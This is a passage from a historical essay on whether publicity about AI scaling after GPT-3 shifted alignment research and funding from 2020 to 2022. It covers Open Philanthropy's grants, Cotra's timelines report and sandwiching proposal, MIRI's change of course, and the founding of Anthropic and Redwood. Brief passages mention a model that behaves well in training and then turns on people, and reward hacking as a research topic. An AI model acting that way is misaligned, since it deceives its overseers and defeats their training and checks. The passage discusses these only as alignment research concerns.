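His other reason came from how training works. Raising the probability of the correct token from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent reduces the loss by only 0.02. Training therefore improves a network's worst skills first. nostalgebraist concluded that small models would already be passable at nearly everything, and that larger ones would do the same things with fewer mistakes, which he called "de-noising". He thought future models would be extremely useful but "banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked.

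He based this on more experience than most people had. He ran a bot on the social network Tumblr that had written about 80,000 posts, and he had moved it in three steps from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion. He barely noticed each change. Two of those steps were to models that EleutherAI had released partly because scaling might work. That one of the best-informed cases against scaling came from someone using these models gives some support to EleutherAI's claim that outsiders would learn things if they had access.

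janus disagreed in a long comment, arguing that steady improvement can still produce sudden jumps in what people can use a model for. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task about 3 times in 100,000. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent. nostalgebraist replied that he had not thought of this, though he noted that many errors in a piece of writing are odd without being fatal. He had also come across preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters. He still expected that models would imitate abstract reasoning better and better without really acquiring it.

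If he had been right, publicity about scaling could not have done great good or great harm. It would have misdirected part of the safety field, because a researcher who gave up theory because of Gwern or Gao would have spent years aligning chatbots that were never going to be dangerous. Some of the work might have carried over, since nostalgebraist thought language models could end up as components of an AGI. Any race that publicity encouraged would also have done less harm, because a race to build something banal does not bring AGI much closer.

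Scaling worked better than he expected. In 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* reported that models were becoming predictably more capable with more investment, even without targeted innovation. But nobody knew this in 2021, so anyone deciding whether to publicize scaling then had to consider the chance of sending researchers in the wrong direction. Neither Gao nor EleutherAI estimated that chance. Gao came closest with his weak scenario, but he treated it as harmless because the models would be harmless, and he didn't account for the wasted work.

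### Reasons at the time and later

Among the people who wrote about scaling after GPT-3, only Gao gave informing alignment researchers as his main reason. EleutherAI wanted to make safety research on large models possible, which is a different aim from persuading theorists to do that research, so the table lists redirection as a secondary aim for EleutherAI. The table includes Christiano for comparison because he argued for redirection before GPT-3 existed.

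| Writer | Reason given at the time | Reason given later, if any | Redirecting alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016 essay | Prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research | – | Main |
| Gwern, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | GPT-3 had attracted little attention, and experts were dismissing scaling | Anger at reactions on Twitter (2024) | Absent |
| Jones, *Are we in an AI overhang?* | Worry that companies were about to build models 100 times larger | – | Absent from the post; he criticized safety research in the comments |
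| Habryka, who featured Jones's post | Open discussion would help people coordinate, and the post was relevant to safety work | – | Absent |
| EleutherAI, on releasing a model | To let people without much money do safety research on large models | To counter the effect of GPT-3's non-release on innovation and research | Secondary |
| Gao | To share what EleutherAI's members knew about scaling with alignment researchers and suggest topics | – | Main |
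| Kokotajlo, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* | To focus the debate about timelines | To show what a trillion times more compute would look like | Absent |
| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* | To learn from writing a detailed forecast and to encourage others to write them | – | Absent |
| nostalgebraist, on larger models | Other people were either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough | – | Absent; he doubted that scaling would lead to AGI soon |

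## 2020–2022: what moved the funders

If publicity about scaling moved safety money toward prosaic alignment, funders should have changed course after mid-2020, and some may have written down why. Open Philanthropy is the best place to look because it was the largest funder and published its grants and many of its reasons for them. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but documents from these years use the old name.

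### MIRI's largest grant

In February 2020, a month after the scaling laws paper and just before GPT-3, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its biggest grant to the institute. MIRI (2020) announced the grant on 27 April. Together with money still due from the 2019 grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of what it expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* puts the foundation's share at $6.24 million. The rest came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

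Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017, though its staff still did not believe in agent foundations. In 2016 they had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the quality of its research hard to judge. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase mainly to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a better case that the research had a small chance of being extremely valuable.

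A separate body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, set the amounts of the next two grants by combining its members' judgments. MIRI's funding rose, although Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the pros and cons much as before.

### Cotra's report on timelines

Cotra's forecasting model was Open Philanthropy's best-known study of when transformative AI might arrive. She asked when someone would be able to afford to train it, as she explained to Filan in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). In simplified form, that happens in the first year when

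S × H ≥ R

where S is the most that anyone will spend on a single training run, H is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and R is the number of calculations training requires with that year's algorithms.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 calculations in 2020, so GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23, would have cost about $3 million. She expected the number of calculations a dollar buys to double roughly every two and a half years, and the number needed for a given result to halve about as often. Together, these trends would let the same money achieve ten times as much in a little over four years. If a transformative model needed a million times GPT-3's compute and somebody spent $3 billion, a thousand times GPT-3's cost, better chips and algorithms would have to supply the other factor of a thousand, which would take until about 2032.

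Nobody knew R, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology, which is why people call her report "Bio Anchors". In one set of comparisons, she estimated how much training a neural network about as large as a human brain would need. The answer depends heavily on what she called the "effective horizon length", roughly how long a stretch of experience the model needs before it can learn from the result. For GPT-3 this is about one second of reading. If a transformative model had a horizon of 1,000 seconds, it would need 1,000 times as much compute, which by the trends above would delay it by about 12 years. Cotra's "short horizon" case covered horizons from 1 to 1,000 seconds.

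She divided her probability among several comparisons of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She estimated a chance of about 15 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives more exact figures of 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

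Astral Codex Ten also says Open Philanthropy commissioned the report in 2020, in which case GPT-3 could have prompted it. But in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled working on it mainly from about May 2019, three months after GPT-2, until July 2020. These dates are from memory, but other records fit them. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, "worldview investigations" (research on the large questions behind its choice of causes) were already a priority. By January 2020 its staff were also consulting outside experts for the AI programme, including a neurobiologist at Stanford.

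Cotra (2020) wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had finished the bulk of the report before July. By then Gwern had published his newsletter commentary but not his explanation of why rival laboratories had no GPT-3, and Jones's post did not yet exist. Cotra did use OpenAI's technical results. She based her estimate of how much data a larger model needs largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, and used GPT-3 as her reference point for short horizons. OpenAI's research therefore reached the funder directly, through an analyst who read the papers.

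Cotra posted the draft on LessWrong on 18 September 2020 and asked for comments. She preferred that people not share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's official view and that the report might contain errors. She did not mention any danger of encouraging AI companies.

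The forecast was also fairly close to earlier thinking. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10 per cent. Cotra chose 2036 to test that claim and arrived at 15 per cent. In the example based on Christiano's figures, even a 10 per cent chance would have given a funder grounds to put about half its alignment money into prosaic work in 2016, if all of that probability belonged to prosaic AI.

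### Cotra's proposal to experiment on existing models

Six months later, Cotra (2021) proposed a direction for alignment researchers in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She observed that GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount of medical knowledge and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was built to continue text, so when asked about an illness, it tended to imitate a random internet user. She wanted researchers to get the best advice out of such a model, even though the people supervising it knew less medicine than it did. People would face the same difficulty, on a far larger scale, with AI that knew more than anyone about everything.

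She called her main suggestion "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For a model that writes short computer programs, the experiment might go like this:

1. Expert programmers train the model with examples and feedback, which shows how well it can perform.
2. Researchers start again with people who cannot program and give them tools, such as other models that explain technical terms, or a way of splitting a hard judgment into easy ones.
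3. The researchers compare the two results. If the second model is as good as the first, the tools have made up for the missing expertise.

The experts provide only the answer key. If the same tools worked for several subjects and for people of different ability, Cotra saw no particular reason they would stop working once a model became slightly better than the best experts.

A reader doubted that the problem was as approachable as it looked. They argued that a business owner who knows what she wants but no law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants, usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who understands both. They added that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Cotra replied in part that trying to solve it could lead to the conceptual progress the reader thought necessary. A related objection was that a clever system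 might behave well during training and turn on people afterwards. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed to detect this, but thought milder versions would probably appear first, in models too weak to do great harm.

#### Why a funder might prefer this work

Some of Cotra's reasons had nothing to do with timelines. She thought funders and other researchers would find it easier to judge progress in a paper on existing models than in a piece of conceptual research. Open Philanthropy had had this trouble with MIRI. The work could also employ many more people. She estimated that a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months, and that the field could in time absorb a constant share, perhaps 1 or 5 per cent, of all machine-learning activity. These reasons would favor prosaic work even for someone who had never heard of the scaling hypothesis, as long as large models were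 available to study.

The main change she described was that more capable models had become available. Until about 2019, she wrote, researchers had no access to models that could outperform people on tasks without a clear right answer, and alignment researchers had mostly formed their agendas before then. She credited others at OpenAI and DeepMind with similar ideas, and said that conversations with Christiano and Karnofsky had shaped her thinking. She did not name any of the essays on scaling as an influence.

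Cotra's model for the work was a 2020 OpenAI project led by Christiano. Its researchers trained a language model on people's judgments until its summaries of Reddit posts beat those the posters had written. When they trained the model too hard toward what it had learned people liked, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, so they added a penalty for straying too far from human writing. Cotra guessed that without Christiano, nobody would have published a comparable study for another year or so. If she was right, Christiano, who had argued for prosaic alignment since 2016, brought this line of work forward by about a year without help from publicity about GPT-3.

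#### Would it speed up AI?

Cotra also asked whether impressive demonstrations of useful models would attract more investment in scaling. She estimated that the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, roughly 100 times what it spent on the kind of alignment work she wanted. An extra dollar for that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it sped up the alignment work. She thought this was possible but unlikely, because investors were already so excited.

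The comparison is useful, but it assumes that equal proportional growth in alignment work and in AI is an acceptable trade. Someone who thinks the alignment work has little chance of success, or that the years before AGI are very valuable, would want a much better ratio. Cotra was not convinced that speeding up AI would do harm on balance. But she thought exciting demonstrations were far more likely than written arguments to attract investment, and that they called for more caution than discussing timelines did.

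She wrote the post in a personal capacity. Open Philanthropy was "very uncertain whether to prioritize this" and was not inviting applications. When asked why, she said the organization had not yet compared this work with other uses of its time and money. She added that the other kinds of alignment research had so far taken up significantly more researchers and dollars.

### The 2021 request for proposals

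By the autumn the organisation had decided to spend money on something close to her idea. Asya Bergal, who worked on the programme with Nick Beckstead, posted *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* on 28 October. (An RFP, or request for proposals, is an open invitation to apply for grants.) It offered up to $1 million per project over two years. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* the organisers restricted themselves to cases in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks. The projects had to fit one of these directions:

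- **Measuring and forecasting risks.** One example is reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Applicants would study how such problems change as models grow.
- **Enhancing human feedback.** This covers ways for people to train a model on tasks they find hard to judge. Cotra was one of the three people who wrote the description, and sandwiching fits here.
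- **Interpretability.** Looking inside a network might reveal that it has learned the wrong goal.
- **Truthful and honest AI.** A truthful model avoids false statements, and an honest one reports what it believes. Such a model could help people supervise it by accurately describing the consequences of its own actions.

Agent foundations did not fit Open Philanthropy's programme. This is clear evidence that a funder chose prosaic work, but it was only one programme, and Open Philanthropy could still fund theory elsewhere.

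The documents suggest that internal research moved Open Philanthropy. A footnote to an earlier draft referred readers to Cotra's report, a 2021 report by her colleague Tom Davidson, and a series of articles by Karnofsky. Staff asked the Alignment Forum for comments on the draft, but warned that they were unlikely to add or drop directions by then. Readers could still have influenced details such as the maximum grant, which rose from $750,000 in the draft to $1 million in the final version. The organisers did not publish their reasons for the increase.

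Open Philanthropy told applicants that they might want to use existing language models and named GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J as publicly available ones. It did not cite EleutherAI's arguments. The mention of GPT-J supports EleutherAI's claim that a free model would help researchers outside the big companies. But Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, so a grant could provide some of the same help.

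Open Philanthropy dated the awards to April 2022 and first put the total at about $14.5 million. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, since updated, lists $16.6 million for 24 recipients, an average of about $690,000. Eight recipients worked on truthful AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on something else.

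Nearly all the people the programme funded were university researchers, at places such as Stanford, Berkeley and New York University, and none was at MIRI. So the programme mostly paid people who already did machine learning to work on alignment, which could make the field more prosaic without any theorist changing direction.

### Grants to MIRI and to Redwood

In 2021, Open Philanthropy made four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, a new non-profit that does alignment experiments on neural networks. Beckstead, who was also helping to run the request for proposals, was responsible for the grants. The table lists them with others from the same period.

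| Award | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | 2 years |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7.70 million | 2 years |
| May 2020 | 10 doctoral students in machine learning | $2.3 million | 5 years |
| 2021 | Redwood Research | $9.42 million (four grants) | – |
| April 2022 | 24 recipients under the request for proposals | $16.6 million | Up to 2 years |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research | $10.7 million | 18 months |

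Spread evenly over its term, the 2022 grant gave Redwood about $7.1 million a year, compared with the $4.38 million a year MIRI received for 2020 and 2021. MIRI's February 2020 award seems to have been Open Philanthropy's last large grant for its general costs in this period. That award covered two years, so the lack of a new one in 2021 is not a sign of disapproval. A decision not to renew in 2022 would be stronger evidence of disapproval, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a reason for one.

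Smaller awards follow the same pattern. Open Philanthropy gave the Fund for Alignment Research $463,693 for projects on misalignment in language models, after an earlier grant in October 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder concerned with existential risk, had given Redwood nearly $1.3 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*. A second funder was therefore backing prosaic work, but this doesn't establish whether it had diverted the money from anything else.

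The large prosaic grants in the table all came after GPT-3, which fits the idea that the model changed the funders' minds. But Open Philanthropy had funded machine-learning work since at least its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and it must have begun selecting the doctoral students, from more than 380 applicants, before GPT-3 appeared at the end of May 2020.

The organisation was also spending much more overall. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger) reports that it recommended over $200 million in grants across all its causes in 2020 and over $400 million in 2021. For AI risk alone, the Metaculus forecasting question *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) settled at $64.1 million for 2021, against a typical forecast of about $50 million. That figure includes policy work, so it does not measure alignment research alone. Redwood's grants were about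 15 per cent of it. With a budget growing this fast, Open Philanthropy could add prosaic projects without cutting anything, and it would probably have made some of the new grants even if its staff had not changed their views about AI.

### What changed Cotra's mind in 2022

In the two years to August 2022, Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2040, and her probability of it arriving by 2036 rose from 15 to 35 per cent. In the Christiano example, the rise in the 2036 probability would increase the value share of prosaic work from 64 to 84 per cent.

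Cotra listed her reasons in rough order of importance, starting with a lower standard for what counts as transformative. She had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the systems could then speed up the rest. She also no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn new skills efficiently, which made short horizons, and so training that needed less compute, more likely. She now gave separate weight to the possibility that transformative AI would take little more compute than a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. The continued success of scaling raised her confidence only modestly, because she had already given an 80 per cent chance that scaled-up 2020 methods would work.

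She thanked Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, among others, for the first of these changes, and Shulman and Kokotajlo for the second. Kokotajlo had publicly challenged her forecast the year before in "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". This is the best-documented link between someone who wrote publicly about scaling and the thinking of a major funder, but it is limited. She thanked Kokotajlo for discussions, not for the essay, and by then Open Philanthropy had already made its 2021 grants to Redwood and under the request for proposals.

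Public writing may also have reached her in ways that acknowledgments don't record. She wrote that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and that most of her social circle accepted them. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite. She listed this as a possible source of bias. She also suspected a bias in the other direction, that she was changing her estimates too slowly because a large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse.

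The new estimates had little effect on funding. Cotra wrote that, in theory, they meant Open Philanthropy should move money to AI risk from causes such as pandemic prevention. But it already wanted to spend more on AI risk, and what it lacked was staff to find and assess grants, not money. She expected shorter timelines to matter most for recruitment, because she and others whose timelines had shortened would urge particular people more forcefully to work on AI safety.

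## 2020–2022: which researchers changed direction

Grants for prosaic work often went to people who already did machine learning, so they are weak evidence that publicity changed any safety researcher's mind. Researchers' careers are better evidence, and Andy Jones's has the closest connection to an essay about scaling.

### From Gwern's newsletter to Anthropic

Six days after the GPT-3 paper appeared, Jones wrote a diary entry about "AI anxiety" that linked to Gwern's newsletter. He later said that he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything for AI safety, even though he moved in circles where he would have expected others to do so. Both the entry and the remark appear in comments that LessWrong lists as Jones's.

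Jones said he was responding to GPT-3, so Gwern's newsletter may only have been where he read about it. Gwern's influence is easier to see in July, when two of his comments, on rival laboratories and on mistaken experts, led Jones to compare theories of AI with abandoned theories in physics, such as the nineteenth-century idea that atoms are vortices in an invisible fluid. Jones was struck by how long one person with a major past success could keep promoting a theory while evidence piled up against it. His comment is the closest thing to a recorded case of a reader who stopped treating experts' calm as evidence because of Gwern.

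Jones worked alone at first. In *AI Safety and the Scaling Hypothesis*, a podcast episode with Jones as the guest, Jeremie Harris explained the problem Jones had taken up. Independent safety researchers want to know how the most advanced systems behave, but they can't spend $5 million on computing. Jones studied small systems playing small board games and found that, at least there, he could predict the abilities of larger systems from those of smaller ones. If that held more widely, people outside the big companies could learn about models like GPT-3 from cheap experiments. EleutherAI had approached the same problem by giving models away.

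By the end of 2021 Jones was at Anthropic, a new AI company, and was urging other engineers to apply. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, he argued that a shortage of good engineering was holding back the safety labs. On his website Jones says he built much of Anthropic's early infrastructure for reinforcement learning, led its work on models that handle more than text, and worked on training large models. He also lists several of the company's early alignment papers, dryly calling prompting and fine-tuning "the two worst ways" to align an AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback the third worst.

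Jones moved into prosaic alignment from machine learning research in London, not from agent foundations, so he was a new recruit rather than an alignment researcher who changed direction. Some of his work at Anthropic also helped the company build larger models, which means his move sped up AI development a little as well as adding to safety research. By the earlier calculation, one researcher starting a year sooner in a field of 400 people makes up for AGI arriving less than a day earlier.

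He may not have been as alone as he thought. Harris had co-founded SharpestMinds, which matched data scientists with mentors, and by 2022 he was running an AI safety company called Mercurius, according to another podcast episode, SuperDataScience's *AGI*. The timing is consistent with a reaction to GPT-3 but is weak evidence of one.

Connor Leahy recalled in the Jim Rutt Show episode *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning* that his "jaw just dropped" when he saw the GPT-3 paper and that he thought it was the future. He was responding to OpenAI's results, not to an essay about them, and he had already built his own copy of GPT-2. In 2022 he and Sid Black, a fellow EleutherAI founder, started Conjecture, an alignment company in London.

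### MIRI gives up on its main project

MIRI also changed course in 2020, but its leaders had not come to favor prosaic alignment. Since 2017 they had put most of their effort into private research on new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains nearly all neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. Some of the project's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different experiments.

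Timelines played a part in the decision. Soares wrote that the work was going too slowly, given how far off he thought AGI might be and how hard he thought alignment was. But he did not mention GPT-3 or scaling, and MIRI had already called the project's concrete results disappointing in December 2019. Lack of money did not force the decision either. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and had raised enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

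Giving up the project did not make MIRI's leaders more optimistic about prosaic alignment. They remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals from elsewhere and said that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble what was popular outside MIRI. MIRI's researchers also continued to work on agent foundations. That year they published work on Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, and on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. Both address the kind of problem that AIXI has because it cannot represent itself as part of its environment.

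Evan Hubinger was the main exception. Besides his survey of 11 proposals for prosaic AI, he spent much of 2020 on debate and suggested two new versions of it. He also began mentoring newcomers, including Adam Shimi, who had asked that summer whether OpenAI was making AI riskier. But Hubinger had been working on current machine learning before GPT-3 appeared, so publicity did not redirect his work.

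#### "I don't know"

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat with a group of invited researchers, who spoke anonymously. MIRI later released the transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One participant asked what he would have the researchers there work on if he could dictate it. Yudkowsky said his first reaction was "I don't know". He thought the situation was extremely grim and that hard work alone would not fix it. The best he could suggest was to prepare for unexpected good news of a kind he could not predict.

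He had a few machine learning ideas to try, but they needed a sizable private project staffed by people he trusted, and he knew of nowhere that could provide one. He was unsure whether Anthropic had time to work with him, or was interested in research other than "stack more layers" or something close to it.

Yudkowsky also described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. He thought a private result uses the least, and each further step uses more, from a public demonstration to a paper, the code and the trained model. EleutherAI, by contrast, had argued that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 was done once the paper was out, so releasing a model added little. On Yudkowsky's view, an essay that persuaded companies to scale would also use up time, and any redirection it achieved would be worth little because he had nothing promising to redirect people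 to.

The transcript opens with Soares putting the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85 per cent. He pointed out that people 15 years earlier had named specific things AI could not do, including basic image recognition, Go and programmer assistance, and that AI could now do nearly all of them. He also thought Cotra's method gave conservative estimates, partly because he did not expect human-level intelligence to need as much computing as a human brain does. AI progress had surprised him more often by being fast than by being slow, so he had adjusted his forecast until the surprises balanced. GPT-3 may well have been one of those surprises, but he attributed the change to progress in general, not to anyone's argument about scaling.

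#### The late 2021 conversations

Later that year MIRI began releasing long chats between Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, and others. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) describes them as raw and relatively unedited. They are the best record of what MIRI's side thought of language models. GPT-3 had not persuaded Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, of the scaling hypothesis. He told Ngo he was still not convinced that developers could get human-equivalent performance simply by extending GPT's design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size.

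Christiano expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends, while Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps that trends would not predict. Their readers debated online whether GPT-3 was such a jump. One argued that it was not, because GPT-3's score on a standard test of word prediction was roughly on trend. Gwern replied that the score was nearly impossible to interpret, and that nobody had forecast the abilities that came with it. Another reader observed that a smooth trend helps only if people know in advance which score brings which ability. A forecaster could predict from a Go program's rising rating when it would beat the best players, because the players have ratings too, but language models had no such reference point.

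Each side therefore saw GPT-3 as support for what it already believed. This matters for whether researchers changed direction because Yudkowsky's view of alignment depended partly on jumps in ability. If a dangerous ability can arrive suddenly, experiments on weaker models may not reveal the problems that matter, and news of rapid scaling is no reason to start running them.

#### Visible Thoughts

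Even so, in November 2021 MIRI offered $1.2 million for an experiment on language models. MIRI (2021) wanted a collection of stories in the style of AI Dungeon, a computer game in which a language model narrates an adventure and the player types what to do. The writers would also record their thoughts at every step. In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a school for magicians. The writer notes that a student has just found a zombie and is about to attack it with fire, and that the player's companion knows who is shouting but not why.

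MIRI planned to train a model like GPT-3 to write such notes before continuing the story. If it worked, readers could use the notes to predict where the story was going and edit them to change it. MIRI wanted about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, or some 30 million words, which it estimated would take 20 years of skilled writing. It would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten acceptable stories and $1 million for the next 100.

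This was prosaic alignment, yet Soares said he did not have much hope in plans that relied on an AI's thoughts being readable. He and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether modern systems could work this way because many other people's proposals assumed it. Soares cited Hubinger, Christiano and others for those proposals, but no essay on scaling. He also thought that MIRI's main shortage, after the lack of any good plan, was of people able to run such projects, and he hoped the prize would attract them.

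MIRI first tried to do the work privately, in mid-2021, because training a model on such notes might also make it more capable. It went public only when that proved too slow, others were publishing similar work and the likely gain in capability looked modest. MIRI accepted openness as a drawback of this particular project, which is nearly the reverse of publicizing scaling to help alignment. It closed the project in 2024. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, recalled that the idea had seemed relatively promising, though still a longshot.

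MIRI was clearly less hopeful by 2022, and it had dropped one of its research programmes and tried a modest prosaic one. Its leaders' view of prosaic alignment had hardly changed. Soares's forecast timeline was shorter than most experts', but MIRI did not connect it with the debate over GPT-3 in its published reasons.

### New places to do prosaic work

Several organizations that began in 2021 took on much of the new work, and their founders mostly did not need persuading. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders came from OpenAI and included Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2020 scaling laws paper and so helped produce the evidence that the essays publicized. Brown was also the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. In the July 2020 thread under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern named Amodei as one of the people at OpenAI who believed in the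 scaling hypothesis.

Anthropic said it wanted to build reliable AI systems that people could understand and steer. Its first alignment paper tested ways to make a large language model helpful, honest and harmless. Holden Karnofsky noted this in *AI alignment research links*, where he also disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded the company. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, the safety field's largest funder, so he could hear the case for scaling from his wife.

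Jones surveyed Anthropic's 24 technical staff early on and found that 12 had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a doctorate in machine learning, though Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time he reported this. He thought the company was unusual, but typical of a continuing shift in the field toward experiments. Most of these people cannot have come from agent foundations, since hardly anyone worked on it. This suggests that prosaic alignment grew mainly by attracting outsiders.

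Christiano left OpenAI, where he had led the team working on language model alignment, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in the spring of 2021. ARC's early work was mostly theoretical. Its researchers studied how to get a trained system to report what it knows when people have no way to check, and in early 2022 ARC ran a contest for proposals. Karnofsky recommended the contest to people with a technical education but no background in alignment. Researchers who preferred theory to training models could therefore also work on prosaic alignment.

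Redwood Research aimed to gather people with machine learning skills and run every alignment experiment that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky would all think was obviously worth doing. A participant in Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat described it as a couple of months old in its current form, with Nate Thomas in charge, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito more or less running it with him, and perhaps four to six other technical staff. Yudkowsky thought Redwood might one day suit his private projects, but noted that it had not yet shown it could build anything like GPT-3.

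Shlegeris is one of the few identifiable people who moved from MIRI to prosaic alignment in these years. MIRI's decision to drop its main project is at least as good an explanation for his move as anything Gwern or Jones wrote. MIRI said that some staff were leaving because it was turning away from work that suited them, but it did not name him as one of them.

Two training programmes made it easier for others to follow. In 2021, an effective altruism group in Cambridge began running AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course of weekly readings and discussions with a curriculum by Ngo. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which paired newcomers with an experienced researcher, began in the winter of 2021–22 at Stanford's student initiative on existential risk. Hubinger, then still at MIRI, was its first mentor.

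| Organization or programme | Started | Earlier work of its founders or first teachers | Their view before the 2020 publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Building and studying large models at OpenAI | Several already believed in scaling |
| Alignment Research Center | Spring 2021 | Christiano led language model alignment at OpenAI | Christiano had argued for prosaic alignment since 2016 |
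| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | Ngo had worked on safety at DeepMind | Familiar with machine learning approaches to safety |
| Redwood Research | Mid-2021 | Shlegeris had worked at MIRI | Shlegeris was already working on AI safety |
| MATS | Winter 2021–22 | Hubinger studied prosaic proposals at MIRI | Hubinger had surveyed those proposals by May 2020 |

If publicity helped these groups, it most likely helped them recruit. Readers of Gwern or Jones had a reason to apply, and from 2021 there were more places to apply to. Jones himself fits this pattern.

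### Why some researchers stayed with other work

In 2020, Jones complained that much safety research suited a hypothetical kind of AI, and a commenter listed several good reasons to continue that research. Those reasons help explain why so few theorists changed direction, and publicity about scaling could not have removed all of them.

**Doubt that AGI will be prosaic.** Publicity could directly affect theorists who held this doubt, because essays like Gwern's and Gao's could raise their estimate of the chance of prosaic AGI arriving soon by enough to justify changing direction. It would not change the direction of someone who, like Yudkowsky, had read the same evidence and still thought developers would need new ideas.

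The commenter imagined a researcher who expects AGI soon but thinks nothing can be done if it is prosaic, so she prepares for the case where AGI takes a long time. This is close to MIRI's objection to Christiano, and learning that AGI is nearer does little to weaken it. If she gives prosaic work a one-in-fifty chance of being as productive as her own, instead of the one in four assumed earlier, the balance point rises from 29 to 83 per cent.

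The calculation depends on how prosaic work compares with the alternative, so a researcher who loses the same amount of faith in her own project is back at the original 9 per cent. That may be why MIRI's leaders could fund an experiment they had little hope in, a year after their own programme failed. The failure lowered the barrier more than an essay on scaling could have, because such an essay doesn't address whether either kind of work succeeds.

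The commenter suggested that changing fields might cut a researcher's productivity to, say, 60 per cent of its former level for an extended period, so that switching would be worthwhile only once she was fairly confident that AGI would be prosaic. If the loss were permanent, the balance point in the earlier example would rise from 9 to about 14 per cent. If the loss lasted one year out of five, the balance point would rise only to about 10 per cent.

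Publicity can persuade people that retraining is worthwhile, but it cannot shorten the retraining. Retraining may also have been easier than theorists feared. Jones thought that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work that it would no longer be the main obstacle to being hired as an engineer. Most agent foundations researchers knew far more mathematics than that. But learning enough to be hired is different from doing good research, and a senior theorist would also give up years of specialized knowledge.

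In 2020, a researcher who wanted to switch might not have known what to work on. The commenter thought this mattered less for people who readily invent projects. Publicity could help only indirectly, by attracting people who would think of projects. Over the next two years, Gao published his list of ideas, Cotra proposed sandwiching, Open Philanthropy invited applications in four areas, and ARC and MIRI offered prizes for particular pieces of work.

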